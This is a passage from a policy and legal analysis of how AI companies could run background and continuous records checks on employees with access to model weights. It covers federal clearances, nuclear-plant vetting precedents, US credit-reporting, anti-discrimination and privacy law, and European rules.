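Credit reports are the easiest of the pilots' important sources to obtain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows employers to use them in deciding whether to retain a current employee, as well as in hiring. California and several other states limit employers' credit checks to certain kinds of jobs.

Anyone can read public social media posts, although many states forbid employers to demand an employee's password. In May 2016, security officials received formal rules for using public posts. But agencies adopted the practice unevenly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Social Media in Security Clearance Investigations*. It quotes a congressman who said an Army pilot program found the checks valuable but costly, with possible legal problems. A company would probably face the same costs, because someone has to work out which accounts belong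 to an employee and what the posts mean.

### Staff who work on classified contracts

A company with classified contracts can have the government check some of its employees against the restricted files. A government agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor the company for a facility clearance. The company then nominates employees who need classified information for the work. The government investigates them, decides whether they are eligible and enrolls them in continuous vetting.

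A company can't use this route to screen its whole workforce. Under federal contracting rules, it may nominate only as many people as the work requires and may not build up a pool of cleared staff for later. If 40 of a company's 3,000 employees work on a classified project, the other 2,960 remain outside the program, including any who have full access to its most valuable models.

Others are ineligible because many clearances are open only to US citizens, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Some of these researchers are citizens, so the share who can't get a clearance is lower, but probably still substantial.

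The company also may not see what the checks find. It learns whether an employee is eligible, but the underlying bank or police records generally stay with the government. The Defense Department's 2014 notice and its *PERSEREC Research Files* (2009), the privacy notice for its research center, list only government bodies as specific outside recipients. Information flows more freely from the company to the government. A cleared company must report adverse information about its cleared employees, and officials may ask its security officer for information.

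This arrangement suits the government, which is protecting its own secrets, but it is less useful to a company deciding who can access its model weights. An employee might lose a clearance, and the company, knowing little about why, would have to decide whether that person should keep access to unclassified but extremely valuable code.

Some employees without clearances also qualify for federal vetting because they use government systems or buildings. The Performance Accountability Council plans to offer continuous vetting for low-risk positions from September 2027 and to enroll the full federal workforce, including contractors, a year later. This could extend vetting to more of an AI company's staff, but only those who do government work.

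### How nuclear plants do it

Congress can give a whole industry access to FBI records. Banks can obtain them under the 1972 law, and securities firms must fingerprint many of their employees under the Securities Exchange Act. Airport workers with access to secure areas undergo federal checks, and airports can use Rap Back for them. Nuclear power is the closest parallel to AI development, since private companies run most of the plants and a single insider could do enormous damage.

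Congress ordered fingerprint checks for nuclear plant workers in 1986, in what is now section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act. The checks apply to anyone who can enter the sensitive parts of a plant without an escort. The plant's operator sends the worker's fingerprints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which passes them to the FBI and returns the results to the operator. Unlike a defense contractor, the operator sees the criminal history and decides whether to allow the worker unescorted access.

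The Commission's rules also require an operator to check the worker's employment, credit and reputation through ordinary commercial and personal sources, and to arrange a psychological assessment. After that, the worker must report arrests and other serious legal trouble, and supervisors review the worker's behavior every year. All staff with this access learn to recognize and report worrying behavior in others.

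The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. The interval is three years for some people in more sensitive roles, including those who control or know a great deal about the plant's important computer systems. An AI company could likewise recheck the administrators of the servers that hold its models more often than other staff.

Workers can see and challenge the FBI's information before a final decision. An operator may not refuse them access solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome.

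Even this strict scheme provides much less data than the Defense Department's. It doesn't give plant operators suspicious activity reports or border-crossing records. It also rechecks staff at fixed intervals, which is closer to the old reinvestigations than to continuous vetting, though staff are supposed to report problems between checks.

Checking AI company employees against FBI records would require a law that defined the jobs covered and named an agency to handle the fingerprints. A state could pass one under the 1972 law, but a state agency would have to read the FBI records and decide who qualified. Only Congress could let the companies see the records directly, as it did for nuclear plants.

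### Proposals to vet AI company staff

The most direct proposal so far is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June 2026. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The agencies' help can include "assisting with personnel vetting," threat intelligence and joint security tests. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also presents the partnerships as an offer.

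Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as the officials responsible. The NSA's AI Security Center is assigned to build the partnerships, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The deadline was in early October 2026. The public record does not show whether the agencies met it or whether any company has had its employees vetted this way.

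The memorandum can't change the statutes on police or bank records. Officials could check names against the intelligence they already hold, or advise a company on designing its own screening. They might also argue that work on frontier models counts as "sensitive national security duties," one of the purposes listed in section 9101. That would stretch the phrase to cover people who don't work for the government or see its secrets.

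Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information and send companies only a recommendation on access. This would protect intelligence sources and let companies benefit from files they can't read. But neither the company nor the employee could easily spot a mistake. Unless agencies added a legal review, the recommendation also wouldn't get the kind that catches errors in cases against contractor employees.

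The same article explains why companies may want the help. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreign nationals access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but it could impose similar ones on another model.

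The memorandum also creates a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on. Horizon describes it as a "vetted pool," so some AI company employees may undergo federal checks to join. Joining wouldn't give their employers any right to the results.

Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency issue guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that the guidance would cover ways to reduce insider threats. The guidance might encourage companies to screen their staff, but it wouldn't give them access to any more records.

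The other is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An auditor could conceivably ask how a company vets its staff, but that would not give the company a right to FBI records.

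### What a company could have found without the restricted files

The ACES inventory gives a rough idea of how much a private company would lose.

| Type of source | Number | Could a company use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureaus, property and vehicle records, sanctions lists, commercial reports on individuals | 8 | Yes |
| Government pay, personnel and drug-test files | 12 | No, but it has its own personnel files |
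| Clearance files and questionnaires | 4 | No, but it can write its own questionnaire |
| Travel, border and immigration records | 5 | No |
| Police databases | 3 | No, but court records overlap with them |
| Treasury financial databases | 1 | No |

A private AI company can obtain only eight of the 33 sources, but the gap is smaller than that count suggests. Most of the 12 government pay and personnel files it cannot obtain would contain nothing about someone who had never worked for the government. The lack of the nine police, travel, immigration and Treasury sources is more serious.

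Of the problems the beta test of 2004 and 2005 uncovered, a company could have found the large tax liens in public records. It would probably have found the multiple felony arrests too, if prosecutors had filed charges in a court its vendor searched. It would have missed the positive amphetamine test, which was most likely in a military file, unless it ran its own drug tests.

A private company could likewise have found only some of the problems identified in the other pilots. Credit reports would probably have shown most of the large unreported debts in the Army pilot. They can also include overdue child support, which turned up in the first database study. But the company would not have identified the people in that study who had suspicious activity reports.

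It seems plausible that a private company could reproduce between half and three-quarters of the valid findings, but this is a guess because PERSEREC has not published a breakdown by source. Suppose that 40 of every 100 valid findings are financial, 40 are criminal and 20 come from travel, Treasury or personnel files. If commercial sources reveal 80 percent of the financial findings, 40 percent of the criminal ones and none of the rest, the company reproduces 48 of the 100. If instead 50 are financial, 40 are criminal and 10 are from the other files, and commercial sources reveal 90 percent of the financial findings and 75 percent of the criminal ones, it reproduces 75.

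The Defense Department's large pilot produced between 0.3 and 0.5 valid alerts per 100 people a year, which would be only nine to 15 a year at a company with 3,000 employees. Commercial sources alone would yield roughly four to 11. AI researchers also earn far more than most soldiers, so they may have fewer debts to find.

A company could make up some of the difference by asking people directly. A questionnaire, an interview and a credit check were the three most productive sources in Top Secret reinvestigations, and a private employer can use all of them. But someone who lies on a company's form usually risks only their job, while lying on the government's questionnaire is a federal crime.

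## Consent, fairness and adverse action: how a company may use the records

An adverse action is a decision against a worker, such as dismissal or loss of access, based at least partly on a background report. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs most of these reports. It lets a private company check current employees repeatedly, as long as they have agreed in writing and the company shows them the report before acting on it.

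State law is often stricter. California law probably lets an AI company check the credit of people who handle its model weights, but it bars employers from using most arrests that haven't led to a conviction. A California company can therefore act more easily on an unpaid debt than on a jail booking, even though the booking may look more alarming.

### Consent to repeated checks

The federal act applies when an employer gets information from a consumer reporting agency, an outside business that collects information about people and supplies it to others. The credit bureaus qualify, and so does a firm that searches court records for employers. A check on a current employee goes through five steps:

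1. The company tells the employee in writing that it may obtain a report. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, this disclosure needs a document of its own.
2. The employee authorizes the report in writing, which they can do on the same document.
3. The company certifies to the agency that it has done both, and that it won't use the report to break equal opportunity laws.
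4. Before any adverse action, the company gives the employee a copy of the report and a summary of their rights.
5. After the action, it sends the notice that the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* demands, which tells the employee about the decision and how to dispute the report.

In *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff wrote that under this federal law, one valid blanket consent lasts as long as the person's employment. The form must state clearly that it covers later reports as well as the one at hiring.

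An employee who refuses to sign an authorization for records checks can lose the job. Lisa Kelchner had worked at a Pennsylvania nursing home for about 19 years when her employer asked her to sign a blanket authorization. She refused twice, and her employment ended. The Third Circuit found in *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center* (2005) that nothing in the act stops an employer from making consent a condition of at-will employment, which either side can end at any time.

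The decision gives an AI company limited support. It isn't binding precedent, and the employer had never obtained a report on Kelchner but wanted permission in advance in case it later had to investigate theft or fraud. The judges left open whether an employer could run a check on someone it wasn't investigating, which is what continuous evaluation does. The company's better argument is that the act's definition of employment purposes includes "retention as an employee."

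A badly written form can also invalidate the consent. SHRM, a human resources association, describes a check-cashing company's form that claimed to cover reports "throughout the course of your employment." In *Desiree Gilberg v. Cal. Check Cashing Stores, LLC* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found the sentence too confusing for a reasonable person to understand. It also ruled that the company had broken the separate-document rule by adding disclosures required by various states.

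California has its own law on "investigative consumer reports." According to *California Court Allows Case to Move Forward*, a summary by the law firm AALRR, the definition covers information on a person's character, reputation or way of living "obtained through any means." A routine search of court records can therefore count even if nobody interviews a neighbor. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires another standalone disclosure that names the reporting agency and explains the nature and scope of the investigation. It also requires a box that employees can check to receive a copy of the report.

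California law is unclear on whether one signature covers later reports. In 2019 a state legislator proposed letting any employer get a single authorization for ongoing reports. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019), as amended by August, limited the change to ride-hailing companies and described existing law as "ambiguous" on this point in its findings. In January 2025 the general statute still had no provision for a single authorization. A cautious company would collect a new signature before each report, which is awkward when the software checks records every day. Renewing consent once a year would be more practical but legally less certain.

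Two California appeals courts have recently held that people can recover at least $10,000 for a violation of the state law without proving any harm, according to Akin Gump's *New Court of Appeal Rulings Find Actual Damages Not Required*. Walmart was the employer in one of the cases. The Supreme Court of California declined to review that ruling, though two justices favored review (*Results from the petition conference 4/29/26*, 2026).

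The California Civil Code's *Article 4. Remedies* (2010) excludes class actions from the $10,000 minimum, so employees would have to sue separately to get it, which highly paid engineers with a grievance could afford to do. If a company gave 2,000 employees the same defective form, their individual claims could total $20 million, even if each person had only one.

### Before and after an adverse action

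Employees must get a copy of the report even when it is accurate. Parker Poe's *Even if Credit Report Is Accurate, Federal Law Requires Notice* (2018) describes a Third Circuit decision that revived a class action against an employer that hadn't supplied copies. FTC staff had already said that employees must get a copy even when a criminal record automatically disqualifies them. The employee might still be able to explain the record or persuade the company that it matters less than it seems to.

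Federal law doesn't fix how long a company must wait between sending an employee a copy of the report and taking adverse action. FTC staff wrote that the wait must be reasonable, depending on the circumstances, and that an employer can send the copy as soon as it receives the report. A company could forward every alert to the employee on the day it arrives, so that the waiting period begins before anyone has decided what to do.

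An employee who finds a mistake can dispute it with the reporting agency, which generally has 30 days to investigate. The agency must correct or delete anything inaccurate or that it can't verify. The act doesn't expressly require the employer to hold the job open during the investigation. If an engineer loses access to a project because of a court judgment against a stranger with the same name, the engineer may win the dispute after the project has ended.

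A private company can't skip providing the copy by declaring the matter urgent, even if its files are as dangerous as a federal agency's. The act has an exception for national security investigations, but only the head of a federal agency, or a senior official the head delegates this power to, can use it. The agency must also give a specific reason, such as a risk to someone's life or to classified information.

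### Investigations of suspected misconduct

Many of these rules don't apply when a company hires an outside firm to investigate suspected misconduct at work. The company doesn't need consent or have to give advance notice, because warning a suspected thief could ruin the investigation. If it then takes action against the employee, it must give the employee a summary of the findings, but it doesn't have to name its sources.

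The exception also covers investigations into whether an employee has followed the company's existing written policies. FTC staff advised that such a policy must be a reasonable rule related to the job, and that the report must bear on compliance with it. That advice would apply to an AI company that wrote a policy against unreported arrests or heavy debts and then treated every routine check as a test of compliance. The exception excludes investigations of creditworthiness, so it wouldn't cover debt alerts.

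California's exception is narrower still, because it applies only when the person under investigation is suspected of wrongdoing. A company with 2,000 people on a watch list doesn't suspect each of them. If its own logs showed one person copying model weights at midnight, it could use the exception to investigate that person.

### The 2024 guidance and its withdrawal

Some companies buy software that scores employees for risk. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that the maker of such software is often a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB's *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) covered reports on current workers as well as applicants, including scores for a worker's "risk level or performance."

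The bureau reasoned that a vendor that trains a scoring model on information from several employers or from public records is assembling information about people, so its scores can be consumer reports. The bureau considered older FTC advice about software sellers out of date because vendors now run and update their products instead of selling a finished copy.

The CFPB withdrew the guidance on May 12, 2025. Its acting director wrote in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau was reducing enforcement and would issue guidance only where it lowered the burden of compliance. The withdrawal covered 67 documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). One was a 2021 opinion that had treated matching people by name alone as a breach of the duty to be accurate.

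Neither withdrawal changed the statute. Employees can still sue over a missing consent form or a report about the wrong person, and lawyers can still use the bureau's reasoning in court. A company that skipped the notices because of the withdrawal would be relying on a judge to read the act more narrowly than the bureau did in 2024.

The federal act doesn't apply when an employer searches public court websites itself, because it isn't buying a report. In California, the employer generally still has to give the employee, within seven days, a copy of any arrest, conviction, lien or judgment record it finds. The employee can waive this right, but the employer must still provide a copy if the record leads to an adverse action.

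### Credit checks in California and New York

California bars employers from using credit reports except for certain types of job. The Labor Code, as FindLaw publishes it, exempts positions with access to trade secrets or similar confidential information. The information must be valuable because outsiders don't know it, and the employer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

Unreleased model weights fit this description well, but weights the company has published don't. An engineer who worked only on an open model would therefore need to fall under another exception, such as the one for managers. The exception for secrets applies by position, so a company can't check every employee's credit just because a few handle secrets.

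The employer must tell the employee which exception applies, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth. The guide also cites a 2018 ruling that a single report can fall under both of California's reporting laws. One check may therefore require the federal disclosure, the state investigative disclosure and a separate credit notice.

New York City has restricted employers' credit checks since 2015, and a statewide law took effect in April 2026. Both laws exempt certain jobs with regular access to trade secrets. The exemptions would probably cover an AI company's New York researchers with access to unreleased weights, but not most of its office staff.

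### Arrests and convictions

In California, employers may not seek or use records of arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, though they may ask an employee about an arrest if the employee is out on bail or otherwise awaiting trial. Many people booked into jail are never convicted, so a company that subscribes to alerts for every jail booking will collect records it can't lawfully use. A feed limited to convictions and pending criminal charges would be safer, though slower.

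A company may use convictions, within limits. California's Fair Chance Act requires an employer to consider the offense, the time that has passed and the duties of the job. The employer must then send a preliminary notice and allow at least five business days for a reply. The law mainly protects applicants, but state regulations extend it to current employees whose history an employer reviews because of a new policy. It could therefore apply to a company that introduces records checks for existing staff.

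An ordinance in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, allows seven days for a reply and limits employers to considering convictions and unresolved arrests that bear directly on the job. New York City requires a similar assessment of current employees' pending charges and convictions, with at least five business days to respond. New York State also forbids employers to act on most arrests that ended in the employee's favor.

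Federal and state rules also differ on old records. The federal act generally stops agencies from reporting negative information after seven years, or ten for bankruptcies. But FTC staff note an exception for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which would cover nearly everyone who works on model weights. California's seven-year limit on reporting convictions applies to well-paid engineers too.

### Off-duty conduct, privacy and automated decisions

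New York protects employees' legal recreation and political activity outside work, such as campaigning for a candidate. The protection excludes conduct that creates a material conflict of interest over the employer's trade secrets, so it probably doesn't cover an engineer who secretly advises a rival lab on training methods. California forbids employers from controlling employees' political activities and generally protects off-duty cannabis use.

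California also bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. If a safety researcher complained to a regulator in March and in April the company cut the researcher's access over a two-year-old debt, a court might well suspect that the debt was a pretext.

The state's privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. It largely exempts information regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but it can apply to questionnaires, travel declarations and computer logs. Employees can ask to see the data a company holds on them, and the company must tell them what it collects and why.

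New California rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such systems have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the main requirements. The rules will apply if software replaces human judgment in decisions such as work assignments, suspensions and dismissals. A company can avoid most of these requirements if a trained person with real authority to overrule the software reviews each alert. Separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, make employers responsible for discrimination by automated systems even when a person makes the final decision.

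### Race, national origin, citizenship and disability

Federal law forbids a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one racial group unless the employer can show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. Rules about debt and arrests could easily have this effect, because average wealth and arrest rates differ between groups. An employer can defend its use of convictions more easily if it considers how serious and recent they are and what the job involves.

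These claims are hard to win. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the education company Kaplan over its credit checks and tried to prove racial effects by having people judge applicants' race from driver's license photographs. In 2014 an appeals court rejected the method and noted that the commission ran credit checks for most of its own jobs. The commission stopped pursuing this type of case in 2025, but employees can still bring their own. An AI company would struggle with the second part of the test, showing that a debt rule is necessary, because no public study establishes that indebted employees are more likely to steal secrets.

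Foreign ties carry more legal risk. Suppose the company flags anyone who visits China more than once a year. Most of the people it flags will be visiting relatives, and a court could see the rule as discrimination by national origin. It would be safer to ask everyone with access to the weights about specific conflicts, such as undisclosed paid work for a foreign government or a competitor. An American would then have to disclose a consulting contract in London, but a Chinese-born engineer would not have to report visiting a grandmother.

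Federal immigration law generally bars employers from hiring or firing on the basis of citizenship status, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Someone on a temporary work visa must rely on other laws, including the ban on national-origin discrimination. An employer may restrict a job by citizenship where a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not because of its own worries about espionage.

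Companies can also make mistakes while trying to follow export controls. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance process had imposed unnecessary document checks on permanent residents. An explicit exception in civil rights law allows the government to exclude people from positions that require a clearance under a national security program. That exception doesn't cover a private company's access list for model weights unless the job also requires a clearance.

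Disability law limits what an employer can ask after an alert. The employer may ask about an unpaid bill, but a question about an illness that led to it must be job-related and necessary for the business. Past addiction can count as a disability, although current illegal drug use does not. If an engineer is arrested for drunk driving, the company can consider the driving where other laws allow it, but it shouldn't assume that the engineer is an alcoholic.

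### Two alerts at a California company

A hypothetical AI company in San Francisco checks 2,000 employees who have access to unreleased model weights. At the government's recent alert rate, it would receive about 90 alerts a year. If it used only commercial sources, it might receive 45 to 70. At the rate of the Defense Department's pilot, it would receive fewer than ten.

#### Lindqvist's debt

The first alert shows that Lindqvist, a research engineer, owes $27,000 on three credit cards and is more than 120 days behind. Because the job gives access to secret weights, California's trade secret exception allows the credit check. Lindqvist signed the required forms in January, and the credit notice identified the exception.

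An analyst compares the account with Lindqvist's address history to rule out mistaken identity, and only two people at the company see the alert. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law recommend both limiting who receives alerts and having someone verify them independently. The company sends Lindqvist a copy of the alert the same day.

Lindqvist explains that the debt came from a spouse's medical treatment and that a repayment plan starts next month. The manager doesn't ask about the diagnosis. The company offers financial counseling, leaves Lindqvist's access unchanged and closes the alert. It keeps the record in a confidential file separate from the personnel file, as the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) advises for financial records.

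Removing Lindqvist's access would probably have counted as an adverse action, since the federal definition includes any employment decision that "adversely affects" a current employee. Lindqvist would have received a summary of rights, a reasonable time to respond and a second notice after the decision. If Lindqvist had filed for bankruptcy, the company couldn't have discriminated against Lindqvist solely for that reason.

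#### Dunne's arrest

The second alert concerns Dunne, who administers the servers that store the weights. Prosecutors have charged Dunne with stealing laptops from a shared office. Dunne denies the charge and is out on bail. The company may ask about the case.

The arrest doesn't prove that Dunne stole anything. California law clearly allows the company to ask about a pending case but is less clear about how far the company may act on the answer. The company's safest course is to look for relevant facts itself. It reviews the server logs, which it monitors for every administrator, and finds nothing unusual. Dunne keeps the job and the access. The company can wait because the servers already require a second person to approve any copying of the weights.

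If prosecutors drop the charge, the company must stop considering it. Dunne instead pleads guilty to felony theft four months later, so the company can treat the record as a conviction. It considers that the theft was recent, involved other people's equipment and bears directly on a job that gives Dunne control over valuable property.

The company sends Dunne the report, a summary of federal rights and a preliminary notice under the state and city rules. Dunne has seven days to respond and sends a letter about restitution. The company considers the letter but moves Dunne to a job without access to the weights, then sends the final notice. The law would permit this, provided the company treated others with similar convictions the same way.

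### Staff in Europe and Britain

Under European data protection law, a company that extends this program to its offices in London or Paris usually can't rely on employees' consent, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. It would need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, and would probably have to assess the risks to employees in writing before it started.

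Criminal records have extra protection. In the EU, a private company may process them only where EU or national law authorizes it, and the rules vary by country. British employers can request a basic criminal record check with the person's cooperation, but they still need a lawful reason to hold the result. Repeated checks on everyone would be hard to justify, much harder than a single check on someone about to gain access to the weights.

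Employees in both places also have rights against decisions made entirely by software. Britain relaxed its version of these rules in 2025 but kept the right to ask for human intervention.

### What AI companies say they do

Leading AI companies have published more about controls on access to their models than about checks on their employees. In 2023, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House they would invest in safeguards against insider threats. They agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights and set up programs to detect insiders who might steal them.

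The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could obtain, access to unreleased model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. It doesn't require companies to repeat the checks at any particular interval.

In May 2025 Anthropic described controls that require two people to authorize access to model weights and limit how much data can leave its secure systems. The security standard it adopted then did not promise protection against sophisticated insiders, including people with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. A records-checking program would cover these insiders.

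None of these statements commits a company to repeated credit or court checks after hiring. Companies may do more than they publish, since a detailed description would help a thief. But the law requires them to tell the employees they check, so a large program of outside reports would be hard to keep secret for long.

### Appeal rights

A clearance holder who loses a case has more ways to contest the decision inside the system than a private employee does. The table compares an employee of a defense contractor with an at-will employee of an AI company in California.

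| | Contractor's clearance | AI company's own access decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Detailed written statement | Notice that a report contributed; more detail for convictions |
| Evidence | Documents the government relies on, with some limits for classified material | Copy of the outside report |
| Reply | Written answer and, on request, a hearing | Written reply; usually no hearing |
| Who decides | An administrative judge, if there is a hearing | The company |
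| Appeal | A separate appeal board | None, unless the company creates one |
| Access in the meantime | The government can suspend it | A suspension based on a report may itself require notice first |
| Courts | Rarely review the merits | Can hear claims of discrimination or missing notices |

Private employees have an advantage over clearance holders only in court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, judges have generally declined to second-guess the government about who is trustworthy enough for a clearance. They don't defer to an AI company in this way if an employee sues it for discrimination. But a lawsuit takes years, and it doesn't help an employee if the company's decision to remove their access was unwise but legal.

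The company could voluntarily close much of this gap by giving reasons in writing, letting the employee bring a colleague or lawyer to a meeting, and having someone outside the security team hear appeals. With a few contested decisions a year, this would cost little. Legal review already catches errors in the government's cases against contractor employees, and a second look would probably catch some at a private company too.

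### Is a narrow program worth it?

Supporters can point out that the employees know about the checks and have agreed to them, and that California's credit-check law exempts jobs like theirs. Nuclear plants recheck employees who could do comparable damage. At the government's rate, a company that limited its program to the 100 people who can copy the weights would get four or five alerts a year, few enough for a careful person to handle each one.

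Critics reply that consent means little when people can lose their jobs for refusing. The checks also cover parts of life unrelated to work, and they burden some employees more than others. An engineer who fears an alert may hide a debt they would otherwise have mentioned to a manager. Foreign-born researchers may conclude that the company distrusts them, and some can easily find work elsewhere.

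The likely benefit is small. If two of every million employees turned to spying or leaking each year, a company with 2,000 people on its list would expect one case every 250 years. AI companies may face a far higher risk, since foreign governments want their technology and their employees haven't been through a clearance investigation. Even at 100 times that rate, the company would expect one case every two and a half years, and the checks might miss it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, wrote that no empirical evidence shows that continuous screening benefits them.

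The critics have the better argument against checking all 2,000 people. The question is closer for the few who can copy the weights without anyone else's help, but requiring a second person's approval would protect against thieves whether or not they are in debt. A company that already requires this could reasonably add a yearly check of convictions and serious debts for that small group, with a meaningful chance to appeal. It would have little reason to monitor anyone's records daily.
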